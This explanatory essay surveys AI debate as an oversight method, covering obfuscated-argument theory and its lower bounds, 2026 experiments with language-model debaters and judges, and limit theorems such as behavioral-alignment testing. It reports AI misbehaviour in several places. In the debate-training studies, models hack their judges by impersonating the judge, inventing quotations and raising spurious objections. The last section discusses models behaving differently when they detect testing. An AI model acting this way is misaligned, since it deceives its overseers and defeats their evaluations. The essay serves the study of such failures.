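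Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the claim is true only if a majority do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and find an error with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 1/4.

To do this for any argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors large enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. He solves a linear program to make the total weight of all the subclaims as small as possible. This minimum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her errors have at least 1 of the total weight ρ, so his chance of picking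 one is at least 1/ρ.

With three levels, a false answer at the top leads to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ³. The values of ρ and ρ³ below are for arguments with 99 subclaims at each step.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, 99 in favour | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Majority needed, 66 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| Majority needed, 60 in favour | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
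| Majority needed, 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 needed | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

For a two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4, so checking a three-level argument takes on the order of 4³ = 64 debates, even though its bottom level has 970,299 claims. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. If each debate has a 1/64 chance of exposing a false answer, 293 debates have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. If all 99 subclaims have to be true at every step, the protocol saves nothing over checking every claim. Many of the physics arguments in the 2020 experiments, like most mathematical proofs, are closer to this case.

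The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in several ways. Bob's computation in each debate no longer grows with ρ, and he does not have to assign a probability to every combination of answers. His best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, which should make training more stable. The guarantee also applies to each question separately. But an honest Alice still has to know the answers to all her subclaims and find a sufficiently stable argument, so Barnes's objection still applies.

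### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of claims, can ask Alice any number of questions, and has unlimited computation. The only restriction is that the checker can request at most m human judgements about claims at the bottom of the tree.

Reversing certain sets of bottom-level judgements would overturn the main claim. The proof shows that, for at least one such set, the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of its members. If human judgement were reversed on exactly that set, the main claim would change from true to false, or the reverse, but the checker would usually receive the same answers and reach the same verdict. In a conjunction with 970,299 bottom-level claims, a checker that asks 1,000 questions has at most about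 a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing some particular change that makes the conclusion false.

A checker whose probability of error is at most e, whatever the human judgements are, must therefore ask at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 levels and e = 0.1, that is at least 52 questions. The protocol asks a number of the same order, apart from the repetitions needed for greater confidence. An older theorem about combining functions gives the same bound, so the bound doesn't depend on a single new proof.

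The bound applies to a particular argument, not to the question it addresses. If Alice can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, ρ falls and so does the bound. The bottom claims also have to be separate questions. If they were all the same question, one answer would settle them all, however large ρ was.

### Relaxing the black-box assumption

The proof relies on black-box access, which here means that any set of human judgements can be reversed without changing anything else the checker sees. The answer to one question therefore reveals nothing about the answer to another. For every checker, some pattern of judgements defeats it, but that pattern may not resemble any real person's judgements.

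Human judgements are related in many ways. Someone who rejects one paper because of a faulty dataset will probably reject others that use it, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing may have learned many such connections. If it had learned them well enough, it could find the weak part of an argument with far fewer than ρ^d questions, which the lower bound doesn't exclude. But a protocol that relied on these connections would need a guarantee that they hold, and a dishonest debater would have a reason to look for exceptions.

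Knowing how a computation works, instead of treating it as a black box, can make its result easier to verify. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, with no second debater. The proof needs a precise mathematical description of the computation, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in the way this method requires, but they say a weaker assumption might be enough.

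*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an example of what such an assumption can achieve. It replaces human judgement with a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier then needs only one query. This works because the polynomial's values constrain each other. For example, two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so if a prover describes the wrong line, checking one of 1,000 points at random will expose the error at least 99.9 per cent of the time. By contrast, a list of 1,000 unrelated answers could contain a single error that one random check would almost certainly miss.

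Any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, but it's not clear that human judgement can. The extension has values at points that match no entry in the database. These points are rather like mixtures of several questions, and people have no judgement about them. Irving had made the related point in the 2025 discussion that, unless Alice has to know the answers to her subclaims, one could extend any problem in this way and always have plenty of "independent evidence".

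Chen and colleagues also have a single-prover protocol for computations whose result doesn't change when up to a fraction ε of the human answers do. The version that uses the fewest queries needs roughly 1/ε of them, and is secure only against provers with limited computation. Unlike debate, the protocol doesn't assume two equally capable debaters, one of them honest, which Chen and colleagues think may be unrealistic. It doesn't violate the lower bound, because such computations already have a low ρ.

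They suggest that asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. This protects against careless mistakes, but it doesn't make a fragile argument robust in their sense. If all 99 subclaims have to be true and three people judge each one, changing two of the 297 answers can still reverse the conclusion.

### Debaters who have to learn the judge's standards

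The protocols above assume that the debaters can already predict the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that, because debate is meant to be a training method, the theory should also explain how the debaters learn the right answers. They expect AI systems' advantage over people to come mainly from facts about the world that the systems have learned and people haven't, rather than from solving problems that require enormous computation, as in the original PSPACE result.

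In their model, the debaters know a set of possible judges and can learn which one is real only from the verdicts. The researchers describe cases in which competing debaters can never learn the correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters still present arguments and counterarguments, but they choose them to learn from the verdict rather than to win. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which describe the best play once the judge's standards are known, but it suggests that rewarding each debater for winning may not be the best way for them to learn those standards.

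Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who sometimes gets the verdict wrong. They prove that in some cases the number of mistakes the debaters make is on the order of the number they would make with a perfect judge multiplied by the number the judge makes. Suppose that debaters with a perfect judge would make at most 10 mistakes, and that a real judge gets 100 debates out of 10,000 wrong. The debaters could then make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of about 10 per cent, when the judge's is only 1 per cent. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is given a supposedly correct label after each guess, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels. Like the ρ^d bound, this result describes the worst case, and nobody has measured how strongly a human judge's mistakes carry over to debaters.

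## Whether debates between language models show the obfuscation problem

A dishonest debater can win by hiding a flaw that neither side can find, or because the judge is easily fooled. The judge picks the wrong answer in both cases, so counting wrong verdicts does not show which happened. An experiment that could tell them apart would need questions whose arguments are long and fail if a single step fails, a debater with a strong incentive to win with a false answer, and a way to find out whether the honest debater knew where the flaw was. Researchers have mostly designed their experiments with language models to test whether debate helps a judge at all.

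### Debates about hidden stories

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts that are often several thousand words long. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main results. Parrish and co-authors (2022) found that one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy on these questions. Michael and co-authors (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and co-authors reported gains with language models as debaters, while Kenton and an earlier team had more mixed results.

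The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two 2024 studies. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Khan's judges could not see the passage, so they depended on what the debaters told them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from debaters finding evidence, not from exposing bad reasoning. Kenton's team also tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images, and the gains over consultancy were smaller on those tasks.

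In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, with each debater defending a wrong answer half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explained that the model judge in earlier work had believed a lone consultant about 90 per cent of the time, so the team trained a better-calibrated judge. Debate was then the only method with which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved. The debaters had an incentive to defend falsehoods, but both could read the story, and a short quotation often settles a reading question, so their arguments were unlikely to contain a flaw that neither could find.

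In the experiments that Anthropic (2023) described, the debate was a single conversation with no tree of subclaims, and the judge considered all of it. The company expected this to make debate less brittle, but also expected that some questions would require extremely large resources to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible. These would presumably include questions that need very long arguments, where obfuscation matters most.

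### Critics that choose their own side

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming grids. One debater proposes a solution, and a second, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

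The gains below are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
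| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two smallest figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the first falls to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge. Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions. Where it didn't, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge seemed to do less of its own work when a critic was present. In a sample of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the researchers found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

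Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps when the critic is a better checker than the judge and the judge tests what the critic says. They call this only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. In June 2026 they rewrote an online account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which they instead attribute the benefit to the judge's ability being above some threshold. In the paper, they had reported that the judge's raw ability did not predict where debate would help. Five pairings are too few to choose between the two explanations.

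The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time, and their scores were within three points of the critic's own. So the benefit came from a second opinion the judge could check, and very little from the exchange of arguments that gives debate its theoretical power.

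Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a similar result in 2026 when it used selection to imitate training. For each of 28 questions in coding, formal mathematics and puzzles, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, acting as the judge, scored every pair of solution and critique. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the solution that the judge scored highest out of, say, ten, and the critic chose its critiques in the same way.

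Choosing solutions to please the judge sometimes made them less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic mostly corrected this. Choosing the most damaging critiques and optimising a further round of rebuttals made no measurable difference to accuracy. The group warns that its questions may be too easy, or its selection too weak, for an optimised critic to matter.

### Debaters trained to win

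Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters instead of selecting among their outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model is rewarded according to another model's judgment, and after enough training the first tends to learn what fools the second. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems like those in an American school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7 per cent of the test problems and did not change during training. The trained model solved slightly fewer than the judge at first but soon solved more.

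In the baseline, the model (Alice) writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In debate, the same model also plays Bob, who sees the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. Bob's reward is 1 minus Alice's, so he gains by getting a solution rejected even if it is correct.

At best, the baseline reached 72.6 per cent accuracy on problems outside the training set, and debate reached 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that result. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the fact that the baseline's accuracy declined as training went on, while debate's stayed near its peak. On tasks with no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, so this stability makes debate more useful than its two-point lead alone would.

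The baseline model's tricks were crude. Alice learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not appear under debate, but without a word limit Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The published results depend on limiting him to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge-hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

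This got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply to him, accuracy returned almost to its level in debates with the normal judge. In a different team's study, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the debaters' solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge got worse.

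### Letting the debaters change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which two strong models start with different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from three sets written to test expert knowledge, and the researchers kept the 620 on which exactly one model was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the debaters.

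Each model defends its first answer for five turns in ordinary debate. The researchers' alternative is disagreement resolution, in which the models look for their actual point of disagreement and may adopt each other's answer. The average accuracies over twelve combinations of judge, pair and question set were as follows.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
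| Both models argue separately, without replying to each other | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate therefore did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. It also did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments, so the exchange itself seems to have done harm. But the alternative's success is less impressive than it looks, because always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent. The two models eventually agreed on at least 96 per cent of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, almost always accepted their shared answer, so it contributed very little. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than the alternative.

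Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both methods. Agreement between two models is reassuring only if neither has a reason to mislead. Under these conditions, disagreement resolution would avoid obfuscated arguments because neither model is trying to make them.

### A recursive debate that failed to learn

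None of these protocols follows a claim down through a tree of subclaims, which is where the problem arises according to the theory. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on one that does, prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, the estimator gives each a probability, and a stronger commercial model takes the place of the human at the bottom of the tree.

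The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its reward stayed negative or near zero. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator's probabilities were close to 50 per cent at every level even though it had the text. An estimator can do its job without locating a flaw, but this one seems to have been uncertain about every claim it was given.

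Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale. They argue that a protocol can reward honesty at equilibrium even if the usual training methods never reach that equilibrium. This may well be true, and the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate leaves it open, since the theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. But their experiment is weak evidence for it, because they also list the size of the models, the shallow trees and the noisy rewards as limitations, and any of these could produce the same flat curves. In particular, an experiment on models too weak to break a claim into relevant parts can't show what more capable models would learn.

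### Whether a hidden flaw would have shown up

Each of the 2026 studies lacks at least one thing that a test of obfuscation needs.

| Study | Length of the arguments | Incentive to win with a false answer | Were errors traced to a flaw nobody could find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | One program or puzzle solution, fully visible | None: the critic chooses its side, and nobody is trained | No: they found judges taking shortcuts or adopting the proposer's framing |
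| Arcadia Alignment | One solution, fully visible | By selection only | Not examined |
| Kenton and colleagues | One written solution and a short critique | Yes, through training | No: they found bluffing, nitpicking and skipped steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five turns on one question | Debaters must defend their answers but are not trained to win | Not examined |
| Guan and Hou | A shallow tree | Yes, but the prover did not learn | Not measured |

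In some of these tasks, a single mistake can ruin the answer, such as a bug in a program or a bad step that changes the result of a competition problem. But the critic can read the whole solution, and can often expose a mistake quickly without finding its source, for example by giving an input on which the program produces the wrong output. An obfuscated argument would be too long to read, and no short test would reveal its flaw.

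Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol because, they argue, the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That does not describe prover-estimator debate well, since the players can go through many rounds. Their conclusion is right, but for a simpler reason. Neither of their debaters had anything to gain from hiding a flaw.

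The study by Kenton and colleagues is the most informative because both players trained to win, and one of its side experiments comes close to the symptom that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Given a fixed set of solutions, Bob learned to classify them well when he was rewarded for accuracy, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Obfuscation would produce this kind of result, where a debater can tell that an answer is wrong but can't get the judge to see it.

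Kenton and colleagues suspect a stubborn judge or noisy feedback, and that seems more likely, since Bob could have examined every line of solutions this short. But nobody checked whether he knew which line was wrong. He might have solved the problem himself, got a different number and concluded that Alice had made a mistake somewhere. The judge's instructions made this worse by basing the verdict only on the final answer. A solution with a bad step can still end with the right number, so pointing to a bad step was not enough to win. To be sure, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem, which in theory debate makes unnecessary.

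A debate can also fail to expose a false claim for a more ordinary reason. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money, and its critics often listed several "flaws" and then withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge no longer trusted them. Someone who looked only at the verdicts might think the flaw had been well hidden, when in fact the critic had been unable to reason privately before responding.

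Alice trained for a long time without producing an obfuscated argument, but she had easier ways to win, such as impersonating the judge, and training tends to find the easiest way first. In the human experiments, too, Barnes and Christiano's team encountered obfuscation only after changing the rules to stop debaters from evading questions and shifting the meanings of words. If model debaters are like people in this respect, obfuscated arguments should appear only when judges have become hard to fool in other ways, and no published judge seems to have reached that point. Experiments with weak judges would then find no obfuscation whether or not it is a serious problem, so its absence should not change anyone's mind much.

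### How to design a better test

In the 2025 discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that too little empirical work was getting into the details of the problem because the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect it. Barnes agreed. She wanted human judges to be well informed, well trained and willing to engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted debate to be judged by "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability", not by whether it beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

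Her reason was that detecting a small gain takes many debates, so each has to be short and therefore shallow. Suppose debate raises a judge's accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent. An experiment needs about 1,470 verdicts with debate and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By contrast, 29 correct verdicts in a row would rule out, with about 95 per cent confidence, an error rate of 10 per cent or more. For the same total effort, each of those 29 debates could take a hundred times as long.

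A high standard also makes failures more useful. If a gullible judge is right 65 per cent of the time, the errors will include every kind of mistake, and a few obfuscated arguments would be hard to spot among them. With a careful judge who is right 95 per cent of the time, researchers can examine each remaining failure to see whether the honest debater knew where the flaw was. Irving replied that he had recently been making the same point about Barnes's own experiments, which held to a higher standard than some of the later ones.

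But a small number of carefully chosen questions gives little evidence of how often the problem would arise elsewhere. Expert judges are also too slow for training, which needs a very large number of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues collected eight verdicts from their judge for every debate. Experiments on trained debaters will therefore probably keep using model judges for most verdicts, with people examining a sample.

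Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes problems with using a weaker model in place of a human judge. The weaker model may be so bad at following arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise, and the gap between two models may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and model judges in its title. The debates covered 100 pairs of statements on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the safety of mirror life, and some judges started with a false view of the subject. If people do correct such views through debate and weaker models don't, experiments with model judges will make debate look worse than it would be with human judges.

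Better judges would still need suitable questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of reasoning with the errors marked, seems to be the closest to a suitable dataset. It lets researchers check whether a critic has found a real mistake or only persuaded the judge that there is one. Debate could get worse on harder questions in two ways. Judges might make more random errors, which gives debaters no reason to lie, or the truth might lose its advantage, so that debaters on both sides learn to push doubtful claims. Marked errors could let researchers tell which is happening, which they can't do from accuracy alone.

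However, a capable debater can usually find an error that an annotator can mark, so the collection does not test obfuscation directly. A direct test would need arguments in which the experimenter knows where the flaw is and neither debater can work it out. The 2020 factoring example suggests how to make them, since anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of a number that nobody else can factor. No dataset built to provoke obfuscated arguments seems to have been published. Guan and Hou list one last in their future work, with deep trees, hidden flaws and branches that differ greatly in how hard they are to check. They recommend trying it only once the debaters have learned to debate at all.

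## Checking whether a result's premises hold for a real system

Most of the debates that researchers ran between language models in 2026 were too short to test the theory of obfuscated arguments. The same mismatch can arise between any limit result and any real system, because a proof guarantees its conclusion only where its premises hold. Five questions help to find it:

- Which hypotheses or strategies does the result allow? The no-free-lunch theorem for preferences allows people who always pick the option they like least.
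- What information and access does it grant? The lower bound on debate grants only black-box access to human judgement.
- Does it concern every case or typical cases? A counterexample to an ELK proposal concerns one possible world.
- Does it demand exact success, or success that is good enough? A driver's route doesn't determine her exact rewards, but an assistant driving in the same town doesn't need them.
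- Is the bad case likely, or only possible? In the vault, a search for flawless footage could make a very rare bad plan a likely choice.

If a premise doesn't hold for a system, the result isn't evidence about whether the method will work in that system. Theorems by Wolpert, Gold and Locatello are useful for practicing checking premises, because researchers have had years to see how much each theorem mattered in practice.

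### Wolpert's average over all problems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms are equally accurate on unseen examples, on average over all possible problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who eats oatmeal every day and guesses each morning, from the earlier mornings alone, whether the bowl will be tasty. Three mornings allow 8 possible histories and 128 methods of guessing. Each method guesses correctly every morning in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If the eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

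Giving the histories equal weight is a strong assumption. It implies that even after a hundred tasty bowls in a row, the next is as likely to be bad as good, so past bowls give no information about future ones. If instead the cook succeeds at some fixed rate, and all rates are equally likely, someone who guesses at random on the first morning and then expects each bowl to be like the one before will be wrong 39 per cent of the time over three mornings, compared with 61 per cent for someone who always expects a change after the first guess.

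There is good evidence that real problems are not uniform. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compressed the labels of real datasets by using trained neural networks as part of the description. A list of random yes-or-no labels has less than a one in 500,000 chance of having a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. On most of the datasets, the labels compressed enough to reject the hypothesis that they were random with extremely high confidence. The same paper found that neural networks favour simple patterns. Networks designed for images did well on data about flight delays and advertising clicks, and GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions. Even language models with random parameters favoured such sequences.

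Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already answered part of this argument. He argues that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to determine which algorithm to use, because a non-uniform distribution could favour any of them. He does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. Scientists usually choose the method that does best on data held back for testing. Over all possible problems, choosing the method that does worst would win just as often, so preferring the usual rule depends on an assumption about the world.

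Goldblum and colleagues' evidence partly meets this demand because it concerns the models as well as the data. If real problems tend to be simple and networks tend to find simple solutions, networks should do better than chance. That won't satisfy someone who wants to justify learning from experience without relying on experience, but an engineer doesn't need such a justification.

The uniformity premise also has an exact version for search problems, where an algorithm looks for inputs that give a function a high value. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions only if shuffling any function's values among its inputs always gives a function in the set. For yes-or-no functions with eight possible inputs, 511 of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible sets have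 this property. This count doesn't show which sets arise in practice, but Igel and Toussaint report that practical classes of problems are unlikely to have the property.

A weaker statement holds without averaging. Every algorithm that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this statement and take it to mean that every such algorithm needs a bias towards some kinds of problem. They add that many standard algorithms take this bias as an explicit input from the user, so the theorem is only a weak objection to those algorithms.

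This reply to Wolpert doesn't apply to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about preferences, despite the similar name. Someone with the wrong bias about oatmeal will make a wrong prediction and discover the error at breakfast. But an observer who mistakes an anti-rational driver for a rational one will still predict every turn correctly, and so will never discover the error. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann argued for normative assumptions.

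### Gold's definition of learning a language

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem concerns a learner who hears sentences from an unknown language and, after each one, guesses which of a known set of languages it is. According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, the sentences can come in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence of the language appears at least once and no others do. The learner must eventually settle on the right language for every such sequence. Gold proved that this is impossible if the set includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

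To see why, suppose the candidate languages are one containing only "a", one containing "a" and "aa", one that adds "aaa", and so on, plus an infinite language containing every string of a's. A speaker repeats "a" until the learner guesses the one-sentence language, then adds "aa" until the learner guesses the two-sentence language, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the speaker keeps repeating the sentences used so far, and the learner never identifies that finite language. If the learner always makes the next guess, the speaker eventually says every string, so the language is the infinite one and the learner never settles on it.

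Many cognitive scientists connected Gold's theorem with the puzzle of how children learn language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that a learner who guesses too large a language will never hear a sentence that contradicts the guess. Johnson (2004) describes how people argued from this that, if nobody tells children which sentences are wrong, an innate ability specific to language must stop them from guessing too large a language. People often took the theorem to be the mathematical form of this argument.

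However, Gold's speaker chooses each sentence in response to the learner's guesses, and parents presumably don't speak this way. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) assumes instead that the sentences are independent random samples from a fixed distribution that a computer could calculate. Under that assumption, a learner who hears only correct sentences will almost surely identify the language, and even the exact probability of each sentence. This works because never hearing a kind of sentence becomes evidence that the language doesn't contain it. If 1 per cent of sentences were longer than "a", the chance of hearing a thousand sentences in a row without a longer one would be about 1 in 23,000. The sequences that defeat the learner still exist, but their total probability is zero.

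The positive theorem has premises too. It assumes that sentences are independent samples, but sentences in a conversation depend on one another. It also guarantees only that the learner eventually succeeds, which could take longer than a childhood. The theorem therefore doesn't show how children learn, but it does show that the impossibility came from requiring success on every sequence, not from the lack of corrections alone.

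Changing the learner's information or task can also change whether it can succeed. Gold showed that learners can identify more kinds of language if they also get examples of incorrect sentences or can ask whether a sentence is correct. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) contrasts Gold's result with a general positive one by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in which the learner only has to produce new correct sentences. For example, a learner that can't tell whether a language allows all strings of a's or only those of even length can still safely produce even-length strings.

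In the 1980s Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that requires only that a learner reach a low error rate with high probability. Gold's definition then fell out of favour, and although his theorem is still true, most researchers no longer study the question it addresses. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, presents the limitations of Gold's definition to students as a reason for the choices Valiant made in his.

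### Locatello's theorem on separating factors

By contrast, a 2019 theorem by Locatello and co-authors did apply to real systems. Researchers had been training neural networks on unlabelled images, hoping that each internal variable would represent one factor, such as an object's size or brightness. They called this disentanglement. The theorem showed that unlabelled images alone cannot determine which variables are the right ones.

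Suppose the pictures show a ball whose size and brightness vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are then also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network whose variables represented the sum and the difference could generate the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures would reveal that it had mixed size and brightness. Locatello and co-authors proved that a similar mixture is possible for any set of independent factors.

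The theorem left open whether some bias built into the networks would lead them to the right variables anyway, much as a bias toward simplicity helps with Wolpert's problems. To test this, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed often mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

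All the premises held in this case. The methods used only unlabelled images, the networks were flexible enough to learn mixtures of the factors, and learning such mixtures defeated the methods' purpose. The experiments also showed that bad solutions were common, not just possible.

Much of the research then moved to weak supervision, which adds a little information about the factors. For example, a researcher can supply pairs of pictures in which only the ball's size differs. One variable changes between the two pictures in a network that has separated the factors, whereas both change in the mixed network. In 2020 Locatello and co-authors showed that knowing how many factors changed in each pair, but not which ones, can be enough to separate them. As with the second camera in the robot-hand example, a different kind of data removed the limit.

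### Whether good behaviour in tests identifies an aligned model

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether behaving well in tests can show that a language model is aligned. The theorem assumes that testers observe only a finite set of situations and that a model may react to signs that someone is testing it. It also assumes that two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others. Testers therefore cannot tell those two models apart.

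The assumption about the two models nearly contains the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro defends it by arguing that the space of hypotheses is very rich, so many ways of behaving fit any finite set of observations. This is true of a language model, but also of a pocket calculator, which could get 10,000 test sums right and still get another sum wrong. People trust calculators anyway, because they know roughly how calculators work and a fault that affected none of the tested sums would be strange. Whether such a fault would be as strange in a language model depends on the model's training, which the theorem doesn't address.

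The proof would hold even if models never noticed that they were being tested. But signs of testing undermine random sampling, the usual remedy for having only a finite sample. If testers pick 3,000 tasks at random from real use and the model handles all of them well, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, without having to rule out every possible bad model. This reasoning assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

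Santos-Grueiro also shows that, if tests and real uses are equally common, the probability of any kind of response can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I measures how much information a model's observations contain about which of them it is in. If a model could tell a test from real use only 55 per cent of the time, I would be about 0.005 and the difference would be at most about 10 percentage points. A model that never misbehaved in the tests could therefore misbehave in at most about 10 per cent of real uses. This is more encouraging than the main theorem, because testers can reduce the possible difference by making tests more realistic. But it helps little with very rare failures. Guaranteeing a difference of less than one in a million would require the model's guesses to be right no more than 50.00005 per cent of the time.

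The paper's simulation shows how much an agent's failure rate can differ between the test and other conditions. The agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava, and every layout in the test has guardrails. One version of the agent is always careful, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs, the careful version failed 0.009 per cent of the time in the test and the other version 0.008 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful version failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other version 48.4 per cent.

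Those figures imply that the second agent failed about 97 per cent of the time without guardrails, so a single test layout without them would almost certainly have exposed it. The example shows that this test can miss a failure, as any finite test can, but not that one agent could pass every test.

The paper also reports an experiment in which Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to answer with one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and another when they said it was deployed. With the original wording, the model chose correctly every time, even for new prompts. With paraphrased instructions, it chose correctly in 459 of 2,880 cases and produced neither label about two-thirds of the time. It also gave the evaluation label about as often when the instructions meant deployment (501 times) as when they meant evaluation (458 times), so it had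 evidently learned to recognise particular words.

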